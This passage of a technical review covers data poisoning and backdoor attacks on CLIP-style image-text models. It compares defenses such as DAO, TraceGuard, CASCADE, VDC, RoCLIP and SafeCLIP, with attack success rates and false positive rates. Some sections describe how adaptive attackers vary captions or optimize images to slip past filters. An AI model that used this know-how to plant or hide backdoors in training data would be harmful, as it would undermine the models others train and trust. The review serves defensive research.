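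DAO reaches an AUC of 99.86%, but most of the images it flags are clean because poisoned images are so rare. Only about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs contained patched images. To catch 95% of them, DAO also flags 0.28% of the clean images, or about 6,400, so roughly 29 of every 30 flagged images are clean. For the clean-label patch, the false positive rate at the same recall is 11.45%, or more than 260,000 clean images. The score is good enough for deciding which images to leave out of training, but it is very weak evidence that whoever posted a particular image poisoned it.

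The clean-label attack is harder to detect, probably because its pictures do show bananas and so stay closer to clean pictures of bananas. On the Vision Transformer, the detection AUC falls to about 70%, but the attack mostly failed there, so missing it matters less. Blend succeeded 95.8% of the time on the Vision Transformer, yet DAO's AUC was only 84.50%, while plain k-distance reached 99.68%. A trainer doesn't know which trigger she faces, so she can't pick the better score in advance. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to detect the poisoned images, then training the desired encoder on the filtered data.

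The older detectors did much worse. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples with unusually low loss, and its AUC on the ResNet-50 with the patch trigger was 27.86%, worse than guessing. In CLIP training, an example's loss depends on the other pairs in its batch, so it is a noisy signal. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. It reached 97.17% on the same attack, but only 48.68% on the clean-label version and 8.40% for the patch on the Vision Transformer. The detection step of SafeCLIP, a robust training method, reached 83.42% on the ResNet-50 patch. Isolation forest, a general outlier detector that ignores local neighbourhoods, reached 99.73%, so even a crude method can detect the patched images on a ResNet-50.

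Huang and colleagues repeated nine of the attacks with a ResNet-50 on Conceptual 12M, where training a single model took 400 GPU-hours. DAO's AUC was above 99% for eight of them and 89.66% for the clean-label patch. On RedCaps, another large dataset, its AUC was 89.07% for the clean-label patch and fell to 93.75% for the ordinary patch. Both datasets are hundreds of times smaller than LAION-5B.

### What the scan costs

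On four Nvidia A100 processors, scoring Conceptual Captions took about 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. None of these times includes training the first model, which took about 100 GPU-hours. The scan adds only one GPU-hour, but the trainer then has to train again on the filtered data, which roughly doubles the training compute. This is feasible for a 3-million-pair dataset. For a model as large as OpenAI's biggest Vision Transformer, a second full run would be a serious objection, and a smaller model would have to score the data instead.

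### Removing a tenth of the data

Since the poison rate is unknown, any cut-off is a guess. For every attack in the table except BLTO, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model from scratch.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
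| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Nashville | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| WaNet | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Blend | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| SIG | 67.3% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Three triggers, one class | 79.5% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Three triggers, several classes | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

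The Nashville filter and the attack with several target classes were weakened but still worked. Adding a second training objective, which uses only images and their nearest neighbours, brought every ASR down to 0.3% or less and raised clean accuracy to between 17.4% and 17.9%. Removing 10% of the data may be more than necessary. Removing 1% was enough for the patch, and Huang and colleagues judge 5% sufficient for the other triggers.

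Removing 230,000 pairs barely hurt the model, apparently because many of them were low quality. Huang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring images in the clean dataset included placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", which websites serve in place of deleted pictures. Each placeholder is still paired with the original caption, so training on it teaches the model a false association. A trainer could therefore justify the filter for data quality, even if nobody is attacking.

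The loss is not always negligible, though. For the attack with three triggers and one target class, filtering lowered average linear-probe accuracy on seven image datasets from 57.3% to 54.2%. The filter will also tend to drop legitimate pictures of unusual subjects, because they too have few neighbours in a random batch. A model with 16% zero-shot accuracy is poorly suited to detecting the resulting damage.

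### A backdoor that nobody seems to have planted

Among the high-scoring images in the clean dataset, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures with exactly the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the pairs, three times the poisoning rate at which the patch backdoor worked every time. They may not have involved an attacker, since a set of stock illustrations with a shared caption would produce the same pattern.

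Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion to test whether models had learned the cake picture as a trigger. They used optimization to find a pattern and a mask (which sets how strongly the pattern covers each part of a picture) that would move the embeddings of arbitrary images towards the embedding of the cake caption. Two penalties kept the mask small and the result smooth. The optimization recovered a cake-like pattern from their own model, and adding it to ImageNet test pictures gave an ASR of 92.38%. They repeated the process on a ResNet-50 checkpoint that the developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, had trained on Conceptual 12M, and the ASR was 98.92%.

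A strong enough search can find a pattern that fools almost any image model, with or without a backdoor, so high figures alone don't prove that a backdoor exists. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same search twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption and reached only 45.37% and 13.09%. The comparison is helpful but not quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures and the shark searches started from random noise, which may explain some of the gap. Starting the shark searches from a shark picture would have been a better control, and one ordinary caption is a small sample.

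Even with that reservation, the finding matters for the other defenses. A scanner may correctly detect a backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint that nobody planted deliberately, and a trainer whose data suppliers are honest still has a reason to check the data for heavily repeated pairs.

### A poor result in a later comparison

Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the training and tries to make the poisoned images look less isolated by adding their SLOF score to the loss, so that training lowers it. SLOF's AUC instead rose from 99.86% to 100.0%. They explain that the attacker can only match the density of one neighbourhood at a time, while the detector compares each image with a fresh random batch. This is only one strategy, however, and an attacker who can only plant data could not use it.

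*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It proposes a rival filter and compares it with earlier ones on nineteen attacks. Against a patch backdoor, one baseline, listed as Detect-CLIP in the results table, caught 4.80% of the poisoned pairs and removed 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than dropping pairs at random. Across all nineteen attacks, it caught an average of 7.41% of the poisoned pairs and removed 3.76% of the clean ones.

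The appendix of *TraceGuard* identifies the baseline as Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples, the code that Huang and colleagues published, and cites their paper. Li and colleagues state that they used official implementations and recommended settings where these existed, but their description of the baselines does not specify the encoder that supplied this method's embeddings or the threshold for removal. Without those two details, we cannot say for certain why the method has an AUC of 99.86% in one study and chance-level recall in the other.

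Nine of the nineteen attacks poison the fine-tuning of models that write text about images, a use for which Huang and colleagues never proposed their detector. These attacks don't seem to explain the low average recall, because it is even lower, at 4.1%, on the eight attacks on image-text pre-training and retrieval. A badly chosen threshold could explain a few rows, such as targeted poisoning, where the baseline removed nothing. It cannot explain the patch result, because there the baseline removed about 5% of the data, and a cut of 1% was enough in the original experiments.

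The small dataset is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues ran the patch attack on 100,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, about a twentieth as many as Huang and colleagues used, and a CLIP model trained on so little data would be poor at measuring how similar images are.

The most likely cause is the encoder. *TraceGuard* filters data before the victim's model is trained, using a frozen public CLIP model. If Li and colleagues also gave the baseline a frozen encoder, they removed the step it depends on, which is training on the poisoned data. There is no reason to expect an encoder that has never trained on the planted pairs to group patched images in a separate region. A separate experiment loosely supports this explanation, though its poisoned images carried no trigger. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, used frozen CLIP encoders to look for subtly altered images in preference data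 (pairs of better and worse answers for fine-tuning a model). After 5% of the data was removed, SLOF had caught between 3.5% and 4.9% of the poisoned images, while DAO and k-distance had caught less than 1%.

In *TraceGuard*'s end-to-end results, training on the data left after the baseline's filtering lowered the patch attack's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, although about 95% of the poisoned pairs remained. The reductions for all the data filters in that row of the table are multiples of 12.5 points, as they would be if the test used only eight images. The 62.5-point drop may therefore be mostly noise, and the baseline's recall is the more reliable figure.

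A direct test would be to run the detector twice on the same poisoned data, once with a frozen public encoder and once with an encoder trained on that data. Until someone publishes such a test, trainers should assume that the 15-minute scan works only after the 100 GPU-hours of training.

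## Filtering before training: TraceGuard against nineteen attacks

The detector of Huang and colleagues needs an extra training run. Curators of web datasets avoid this by filtering their image-text pairs with a CLIP model that someone else has already trained. They filter for quality, but this also removes many crude poisons.

### Dropping pairs with low CLIP scores

*LAION-5B* (2022) reports that LAION embedded each image and caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and computed a CLIP score, the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, puts the raw collection at 50 billion pairs. Filtering removed about 90% of the data and left 5.85 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption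 19M)* (2025). Some curators instead score pairs with a data filtering network, a separate model trained on examples of good pairs.

LAION applied its threshold when it compiled the list, so an image that someone swaps in later isn't checked against it unless the trainer scores the downloaded images again.

How well CLIP score separates poisoned pairs from clean ones depends on how many poisons a trainer can tolerate missing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, ran nine backdoor attacks on Conceptual Captions with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. CLIP score had an average AUC of 96.14%, and its lowest, 78.64%, was for a clean-label attack. But a threshold strict enough to catch every poisoned pair would also have discarded 45.84% of the clean ones, because the least suspicious poisons scored as well as ordinary web pairs. Even a few missed poisons can matter, since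 some of Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks succeeded with three poisoned pairs among 3 million.

Chen and colleagues propose a two-stage filter, CASCADE. It first uses part of an image-captioning model to estimate the text embedding a picture should have, then compares the picture's similarity to that estimate with its similarity to the actual caption. CASCADE treats the captions of the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as a sample of the attacker's captions. It then compares the undecided captions with this sample, assuming that planted captions all concern the same target and so lie close together. Catching every poisoned pair meant discarding 5.79% of the clean pairs on average. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack by optimizing the trigger and varying the captions, that share rose to 11.38%.

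CASCADE has a statistical guarantee on the share of poisons it misses, but the guarantee assumes that the 100 sampled pairs are typical poisons. That may be true at a poison rate of 0.5%, but if the dataset contains only three planted pairs, at least 97 of the 100 would be clean.

The same experiments seem to support the density-based detector, which needed to discard 7.85% of the clean pairs on average, but their figures need checking. For the patch, the table lists a false positive rate of 2.06% at full recall, which implies an AUC of at least 97.94%, yet the listed AUC is 95.27%. That AUC and three others exactly match those Huang and colleagues published for a Vision Transformer, although Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50.

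### Questioning a model about the picture

A vision-language model can check a caption more thoroughly than a single similarity score can. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one to filter labelled image datasets. The language model GPT-3.5 writes questions that fit the label, such as "Is the object in the image designed for flying in the air?" for "airplane". InstructBLIP, the vision-language model, answers them from the image and also describes the image in general terms, and GPT-3.5 judges whether the description fits the label. The score is the share of answers that agree with the label, and the filter drops any image that scores below one half.

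With eight questions per image on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, VDC caught 99.94% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.55% of the clean ones. On ten breeds of dog, which are harder to tell apart, it caught 98.68% and wrongly flagged 4.12%. Every attack in these tests changed the label, and Zhu and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for clean-label backdoors.

VDC did much worse on captions. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it discarded about 31% of the clean pairs in all five attacks on a 100,000-pair sample of Conceptual Captions, probably because web captions often mention things that the picture doesn't show. Computation is another obstacle, since asking eight questions about each of a billion pairs means generating eight billion answers. Writing the questions also takes a lot of computation, because VDC writes them once per class and a web dataset has almost as many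 distinct captions as pairs.

### Pairs with nothing wrong in them

CLIP score and VDC both judge one pair at a time, so clean-label attacks can get past them.

*Shadowcast* (2024) introduced an attack of this kind on models that write text about images. To a person, each planted example looks like a picture with matching text, but the examples teach the model to confuse one concept with another. MP-Nav strengthens such attacks by choosing more carefully which concepts and examples to poison. In tests by Li and colleagues, CLIP-score filtering caught 97.40% of the pairs in an ordinary patch backdoor but none of the pairs in Shadowcast or MP-Nav. VDC caught 14% of the Shadowcast examples and none from MP-Nav.

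### What a set of poisons has to do

TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues proposed in September 2026, instead compares each example with the rest of the dataset. They reason that an attacker can make every planted pair look ordinary, but the pairs must still change the model together, and that joint effect may leave traces in the data.

Let $\Delta J$ be the change in the model's behaviour that the poisons cause, and suppose the attack succeeds if this change is at least $\kappa$. To a first approximation,

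$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon \sum_{z} I(z)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, $z$ is a pattern that several poisons share (a trigger or a repeated phrase, for instance), $I(z)$ is the combined influence of the poisons that carry it, and $R$ is everything the approximation leaves out. If $R$ alone is too small to make the attack succeed, at least one pattern must have an influence of at least $(\kappa - |R|)/(\epsilon m)$, where $m$ is the number of patterns. The influence of a pattern depends on how common it is among the poisons and on whether the training updates from those poisons push the model in the same direction.

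This argument constrains what the poisons do to the victim's model, which a filter that runs before training cannot observe. TraceGuard instead uses a frozen CLIP model to measure relationships between examples. Li and colleagues call it an empirical prediction that the relevant patterns appear in these measurements, and the derivation does not guarantee it.

### Six measurements

TraceGuard finds the ten nearest neighbours of each example twice, once by picture and once by text, and computes six features.

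| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | similarity of the example's text to the texts of the most similar pictures | low |
| Text-to-image support | similarity of its picture to the pictures that accompany the most similar texts | low |
| Neighbour disagreement | whether moving to picture neighbours and then to text neighbours leads to different examples than the reverse order | high |
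| Support gap | how much less alike the example and its neighbours are in the other medium | high |
| Text-span frequency | share of the dataset that contains the example's most common short phrase | high |
| Text-span erasure gain | how far image-to-text support rises when one phrase is deleted | high |

For example $i$, with text embedding $e_y(y_i)$ and the set $\mathcal{N}_x(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours by picture, image-to-text support is

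$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_x(i)} \langle e_y(y_i),\, e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. If $S^{-z}(i)$ is the same quantity after deleting phrase $z$ from the text, the erasure gain is the largest rise that any deletion produces, or zero if none helps:

$$E(i) = \max_{z}\,\left[S^{-z}(i) - S(i)\right]_+$$

Suppose an attacker pairs the spaniel photo with "a spaniel on a sofa, ripe banana". Most of the caption is true, so the pair might pass a CLIP-score threshold. Let $k = 2$, and suppose the two most similar pictures show other dogs on furniture and have accurate captions. The similarities in this example are invented.

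| Text of the planted pair | Similarity to neighbour 1's caption | Similarity to neighbour 2's caption | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| full caption | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| without "spaniel" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| without "on a sofa" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| without "ripe banana" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Erasing the attacker's phrase gives an erasure gain of 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Erasing a photographer's name from the end of a clean caption could give a similar gain, so TraceGuard also checks how often a phrase recurs.

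To test the prediction, Li and colleagues made weaker versions of five attacks, with the same number of poisons but less effect on the model. The features separated poisons from clean examples more clearly as the attack grew stronger. At a false positive rate of 5%, neighbour disagreement alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons and 75% of those from MP-Nav, while CLIP score caught at most 13% in any of the five attacks. The best single feature for BadCLIP, a backdoor with an optimized visual trigger, caught only 28%. The theory doesn't divide the features cleanly, because a simple measure of how crowded an image's neighbourhood is, which Li and colleagues say an attacker can fake, also caught 75% of the MP-Nav poisons.

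### From rankings to a removal

No single feature exposes every attack, so TraceGuard combines features into five rankings of the dataset and counts how many of them place each example in their top 10%. It then picks as its base the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts, and sets a cutoff in that ranking.

The contrast $c(p)$ is the average count among the top fraction $p$ minus the average among the rest. From a fixed list of fractions between 1% and 70%, TraceGuard considers those with a contrast of at least 1 and picks the one with the largest $p\,(c(p) - 2)$. If the contrast is 4 for the top 2%, 3.5 for the top 5% and 2.5 for the top 10%, the products are 0.04, 0.075 and 0.05, so TraceGuard cuts at 5%.

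TraceGuard can refine the resulting set before removing any examples. If many members share a phrase that is rare in the dataset as a whole, it can replace the set with all examples that contain the phrase, wherever they rank. If feature values drop sharply below a small group at the top, it can also narrow the set to that group. It then removes whichever of these sets has the highest contrast. On MP-Nav, this refinement raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and cut the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

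### Results on nineteen attacks

Li and colleagues tested these filters on the same nineteen attacks as the detector of Huang and colleagues, including two that they adapted from image-only training. Each cell in this selection gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.40% / 4.55% | 98.40% / 31.01% | 100.00% / 4.53% |
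| Targeted poisoning | 100.00% / 4.82% | 32.00% / 31.01% | 100.00% / 4.81% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.67% / 4.12% | 93.78% / 31.11% | 91.33% / 4.14% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.33% / 4.94% | 89.67% / 31.03% | 100.00% / 4.72% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.11% / 4.82% | 74.65% / 65.52% | 100.00% / 5.26% |
| Shadowcast | 0.00% / 5.18% | 14.00% / 23.41% | 100.00% / 7.39% |
| MP-Nav | 0.00% / 5.09% | 0.00% / 23.41% | 100.00% / 4.45% |
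| BadMLLM | 6.48% / 4.43% | 11.56% / 7.76% | 99.45% / 16.17% |
| Mean of all 19 | 36.54% / 4.55% | 46.90% / 23.04% | 98.44% / 5.38% |

TraceGuard is hardly better than a CLIP-score threshold against the patch backdoor and targeted poisoning. It outperforms the threshold mainly on attacks that keep each image-text pair plausible, but some of those tests are small. The recall figures for MP-Nav are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used about twenty poisoned examples.

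For models trained on the filtered data, the attack metric (usually the ASR) was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% in 17. The improvement depends on which examples TraceGuard removes, not just how many. BadCLIP succeeded 67.19% of the time without a filter, 57.51% after random removal of as many examples as TraceGuard removes, and 0.06% after filtering with TraceGuard.

Two attacks remained strong after filtering. TokenSwap, a backdoor in caption-writing models, still succeeded 39.2% of the time. The success rate of ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons CLIP through its captions, rose from 93.1% to 94.0%, even though TraceGuard had caught 91.33% of its poisons. To investigate this failure, Li and colleagues removed different sets of examples in a separate run with one training seed.

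| Removed from the ToxicTextCLIP data | ASR |
|---|---|
| nothing | 81.16% |
| the poisons TraceGuard detected, and no clean pairs | 78.98% |
| everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.72% |
| the same number of random clean pairs | 94.42% |
| all poisons | 1.55% |

The filter missed fewer than one in eleven poisoned pairs, but those were enough to keep the attack almost as effective. This agrees with Carlini and Terzis's evidence that the number of planted pairs matters more than their share of the data, and it means that recall alone is a poor measure of safety. Discarding clean pairs may even have helped the attacker by raising the share of poisoned pairs in the remaining data.

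Filtering also lowered clean-task performance in some cases, by 18.8 points on Shadowcast and 14.2 on MP-Nav, and false alarms were not the main cause. When Li and colleagues removed only the Shadowcast poisons and kept every clean example, performance still fell from 90.17% to 69.50%. The model had apparently learned something useful from the poisons too, as one might expect when the text fits the picture.

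### An attacker who knows the filter

Li and colleagues then adapted three of the attacks with full knowledge of TraceGuard. They varied the wording of the planted texts, adjusted the planted images so their neighbourhoods looked ordinary, or did both.

TraceGuard still caught every BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav poison when the attacker varied the wording. Adjusting the images evaded the filter in some cases, but it also ruined the attack. When the attacker made both changes, using four alternative wordings, TraceGuard caught only 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons, but the attack's success rate on a model trained without filtering fell from 87.40% to 8.07%. This matches the theory, since hiding the joint influence should weaken it.

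Text-Guided Backdoor, which attacks image retrieval through a trigger word, is a counterexample. With two alternative wordings, the filter's recall fell from 100% to 12.67%, while the attack's success rate rose from 26.46% to 33.88% without a filter and from 1.55% to 16.49% after filtering. The results varied widely between training seeds, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the loss of recall is too large to be noise. The images were optimized for only 40 steps, and an attacker who ran more steps might find images that evade the filter without spoiling the attack.

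### Conditions that break the filter

TraceGuard measures everything with one frozen encoder, OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other encoders, keeping the same settings, and reported the recall for each attack. The table gives the averages.

| Encoder | Mean recall | Attacks with at least 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 19 of 19 |
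| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 12 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 11 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 10 |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 4 |

Li and colleagues used the poison labels only for evaluation and kept the settings fixed across attacks. But the method works on every attack with one encoder and on four of them with another, so its settings probably suit the first encoder. The 98.44% is therefore best read as a result for that encoder on these datasets.

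TraceGuard's results also varied with the poison rate. When Li and colleagues resampled the BadCLIP++ data at different rates, TraceGuard missed every poison at all four nonzero rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. Yet it caught every poison in the main comparison, where the figures imply a poison rate of about 0.3%. Li and colleagues don't explain the contradiction. If resampling the data is enough to make TraceGuard miss every poison, a trainer can't infer much from a single good result.

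Mixing several attacks in one dataset also caused misses, perhaps because TraceGuard selects a single set of examples to remove. In a mixture of patch backdoor and BadCLIP++ pairs, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.67% of the patched ones. A CLIP-score threshold catches patched pairs easily, so trainers who use TraceGuard should also use one.

The procedure also always removes something. If no fraction reaches the required contrast, it removes the smallest, 1%. On datasets without any poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. In the mixed dataset, it removed 41.42% of the examples from Conceptual Captions but 5.73% of those from one part of COCO, a set of captioned photographs, so a filter like this can change a dataset's subject matter.

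### A billion pairs

Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 of the billion pairs in a web dataset. If each filter performed as it did on average in the nineteen tests, the results would be as follows.

| Filter | Planted pairs caught | Clean pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 365 | 45 million |
| VDC | 469 | 230 million |
| TraceGuard | 984 | 54 million |

TraceGuard would discard about 55,000 clean pairs for every poisoned pair it caught. A trainer might accept that, given that LAION discarded nine in ten pairs for quality. Sixteen poisoned pairs would remain, and nobody has tested whether so few can affect a model trained on a billion pairs.

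TraceGuard may well do worse in this example, because the poison rate is 0.0001%, thousands of times lower than in the BadCLIP++ test where it caught everything. The smallest fraction it considers is 1%, or ten million pairs here. Even if all 1,000 poisons were among them and near the top of all five rankings, they would raise the set's average count by only 0.0005, far below the required contrast of 1. The clean pairs would therefore determine the cutoff. A planted phrase wouldn't help much either, since it has to recur in a substantial part of the provisional set. Only a sharp drop in feature values could still reveal the poisons.

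The largest dataset in the tests had 591,753 examples. Scoring it took between 79 and 107 minutes, depending on the encoder, and selecting the examples to remove took about two more hours. Scoring time grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so scoring a billion pairs, about 1,700 times as many, would take three to four months on the same hardware. A large laboratory could divide that work among many machines.

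On this evidence, TraceGuard suits fine-tuning better than pre-training. Fine-tuning datasets often have only thousands of examples, so a few dozen poisons make up a noticeable share, and it is practical to train with and without the flagged examples and compare the results.

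## Training that resists poisoned pairs: RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Even a good filter can miss enough poisoned pairs for an attack to succeed, so a trainer may also want a training procedure that learns less from those that remain. The two best-known procedures for CLIP are RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, both by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, and *Better Safe than Sorry* (2024) introduced SafeCLIP.

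RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both rely on the model learning poisoned pairs more slowly than clean ones early in training. Thousands of dog photos with dog captions push the two encoders in roughly the same direction, so the similarity between each photo and its caption rises quickly. A spaniel photo with a banana caption pushes in a direction that few other pairs support, so its similarity rises more slowly. Both methods try to keep the poisoned pair's similarity from catching up.

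### RoCLIP: borrowing another caption

RoCLIP changes ordinary CLIP training in four steps:

1. The trainer fills a queue, called the pool, with the embeddings of random captions. The pool is about 2% of the size of the dataset.
2. In most passes over the data, she trains with the usual contrastive loss, but on randomly altered copies of each pair. She crops, flips, blurs or recolours the picture, and swaps or deletes words in the caption.
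3. In every $K$-th pass, she ignores each picture's own caption and uses the pool caption closest to the picture.
4. After each batch, the batch's captions join the pool and the oldest ones leave it.

If $x_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$ and $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool, the borrowed caption is

$$c(i) = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos(x_i, p)$$

The loss is the symmetric contrastive loss with $c(i)$ in place of the picture's own caption. The negatives are the captions that the other pictures in the batch borrowed.

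Suppose an attacker has planted the spaniel photo with the caption "a ripe banana", and the pool holds four captions. The similarities are invented.

| Caption in the pool | Similarity to the spaniel photo |
|---|---|
| "a puppy in the park" | 0.31 |
| "a sofa by the window" | 0.17 |
| "bananas on a market stall" | 0.09 |
| "a red bicycle" | 0.06 |

In a matching pass, training pairs the photo with the puppy caption, which pulls the photo's embedding towards dogs. It would pair a genuine banana photo with the market-stall caption, which is less exact than its own but still about bananas.

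With $K = 3$, two of every three passes still train on the planted pair. If those passes bring the spaniel image close enough to the banana captions, the next matching pass will choose a banana caption and strengthen the false link. This may be why RoCLIP models become easier to poison with longer training. Yang and colleagues stopped after 24 passes because of that problem.

The RoCLIP experiments used a million random pairs from Conceptual Captions and a ResNet-50 image encoder. The targeted poisoning attack used 50 planted pairs for each of 16 pictures. RoCLIP lowered the number of pictures for which the attack succeeded from 15 (93.75%) to 2 (12.5%). The backdoor attack used 150 planted pictures with a patch, and RoCLIP lowered its success rate on 300 patched ImageNet pictures from 78% to 0%.

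A smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs separates the effect of the pool from the effect of the random alterations. The last column gives linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images in ten classes.

| Training | Targeted ASR | Backdoor ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| alterations only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |
| pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% |
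| both (RoCLIP) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

The alterations alone stopped nearly all of the backdoor. The patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop would often remove it, so a trigger that covers the whole picture is a harder test. The alterations also account for RoCLIP's gain in accuracy over ordinary CLIP. Adding the pool to them lowered accuracy by almost six points.

### SafeCLIP: a safe set that grows

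While developing RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues tried dropping the least similar pairs after the first training pass, since planted pairs start with low similarity. They set the threshold using their knowledge of which pairs were planted, but at a poison rate of 0.1%, removing three quarters of the planted pairs would still have meant discarding 98.3% of the clean ones. After one ordinary pass, the model had already learned too much of the false link and too little about everything else.

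SafeCLIP therefore delays the moment at which pictures meet captions:

1. For five passes, the trainer trains the image encoder on pictures alone and the text encoder on captions alone. The image encoder learns to give altered copies of the same photo similar embeddings and different photos different ones. The text encoder does the same with captions.
2. For one pass, she applies the CLIP loss to all pairs at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.
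3. She computes every pair's cosine similarity and divides the pairs into a safe set and a risky set.
4. She trains with the CLIP loss on altered copies of the safe pairs only. On the risky pairs, she continues to train each encoder separately.
5. After each pass, she ranks the pairs by similarity again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

In the first step, an attacker's many copies of one photo, or many photos with one patch, could cluster tightly together. SafeCLIP therefore keeps a pool of recent embeddings and matches each altered copy of an image with the original's nearest neighbour in that pool. This pulls the spaniel photo towards other dogs, even if the dataset holds fifty copies of it.

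The division in the third step uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the similarities as a blend of two bell curves, one low and one high. If the curves have means $\mu_1 < \mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the probability that a pair with similarity $s_i$ belongs to the high curve is

$$p_i = \frac{w_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}{w_1\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+w_2\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}$$

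where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $s_i$. A pair is safe if $p_i$ exceeds 0.9. Let the means be 0.1 and 0.3, both standard deviations 0.1, and the weights equal. A dog photo with an accurate caption and a similarity of 0.35 gets a probability of 0.95 and enters the safe set. One with a vague caption and a similarity of 0.25 gets 0.73 and counts as risky, although it is genuine.

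The planted spaniel's picture and caption move even further apart. During the warm-up, the picture moves towards other dogs and the caption towards other banana captions. The slow pass links dog pictures with dog captions in general, which leaves the planted pair with a similarity of, say, 0.05. Its probability of being clean is also 0.05, so it goes into the risky set. While it is there, training still uses the photo and the caption but never pulls them together.

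A filter has to find nearly all the poisoned pairs, whereas SafeCLIP needs only a subset of almost entirely clean pairs to start. On a million pairs with 500 planted ones, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data, and Yang and colleagues measured a poison rate of 0.000375% in it, or less than one planted pair on average. This result depended on running the slow pass exactly once. Without it, 12.28% of the planted pairs got into the safe set, and with a second one, 6.8% did. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarged the safe set to 45.2% of the data and raised its poison rate about 17-fold.

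Growing the safe set later in training is riskier, because a safe set that covered the whole dataset would contain every planted pair. In the longest run, 64 passes over a million pairs, the safe set reached 80% of the data, but neither targeted poisoning nor the patch backdoor succeeded.

### Attack success and accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on Conceptual Captions and three smaller datasets. The poison rate was 0.05% for targeted poisoning and the patch backdoor, and 0.15% for the other backdoors. Visual Genome is a set of photographs with detailed descriptions. The figures below are attack success rates.

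| Dataset | Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions | Patch | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions | Clean-label backdoor | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions | Blend | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Conceptual Captions | WaNet | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Visual Genome | Targeted poisoning | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
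| Visual Genome | Blend | 90.3% | 9.6% | 5% |

SafeCLIP reports cutting the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0% and that of backdoors from up to 100% to 0%. This holds in most of these tests. The main exception is the faint overlay (Blend) on Visual Genome. RoCLIP, run here with $K = 2$, did equally well on Conceptual Captions.

The methods differ much more in accuracy. When trained on Conceptual Captions, ordinary CLIP reached 19.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, SafeCLIP 18.2% and RoCLIP 5.8%. Averaged over ten datasets, RoCLIP lost 9.7 points of zero-shot accuracy and 8.3 points of linear-probe accuracy, while SafeCLIP gained 0.9 and 0.5.

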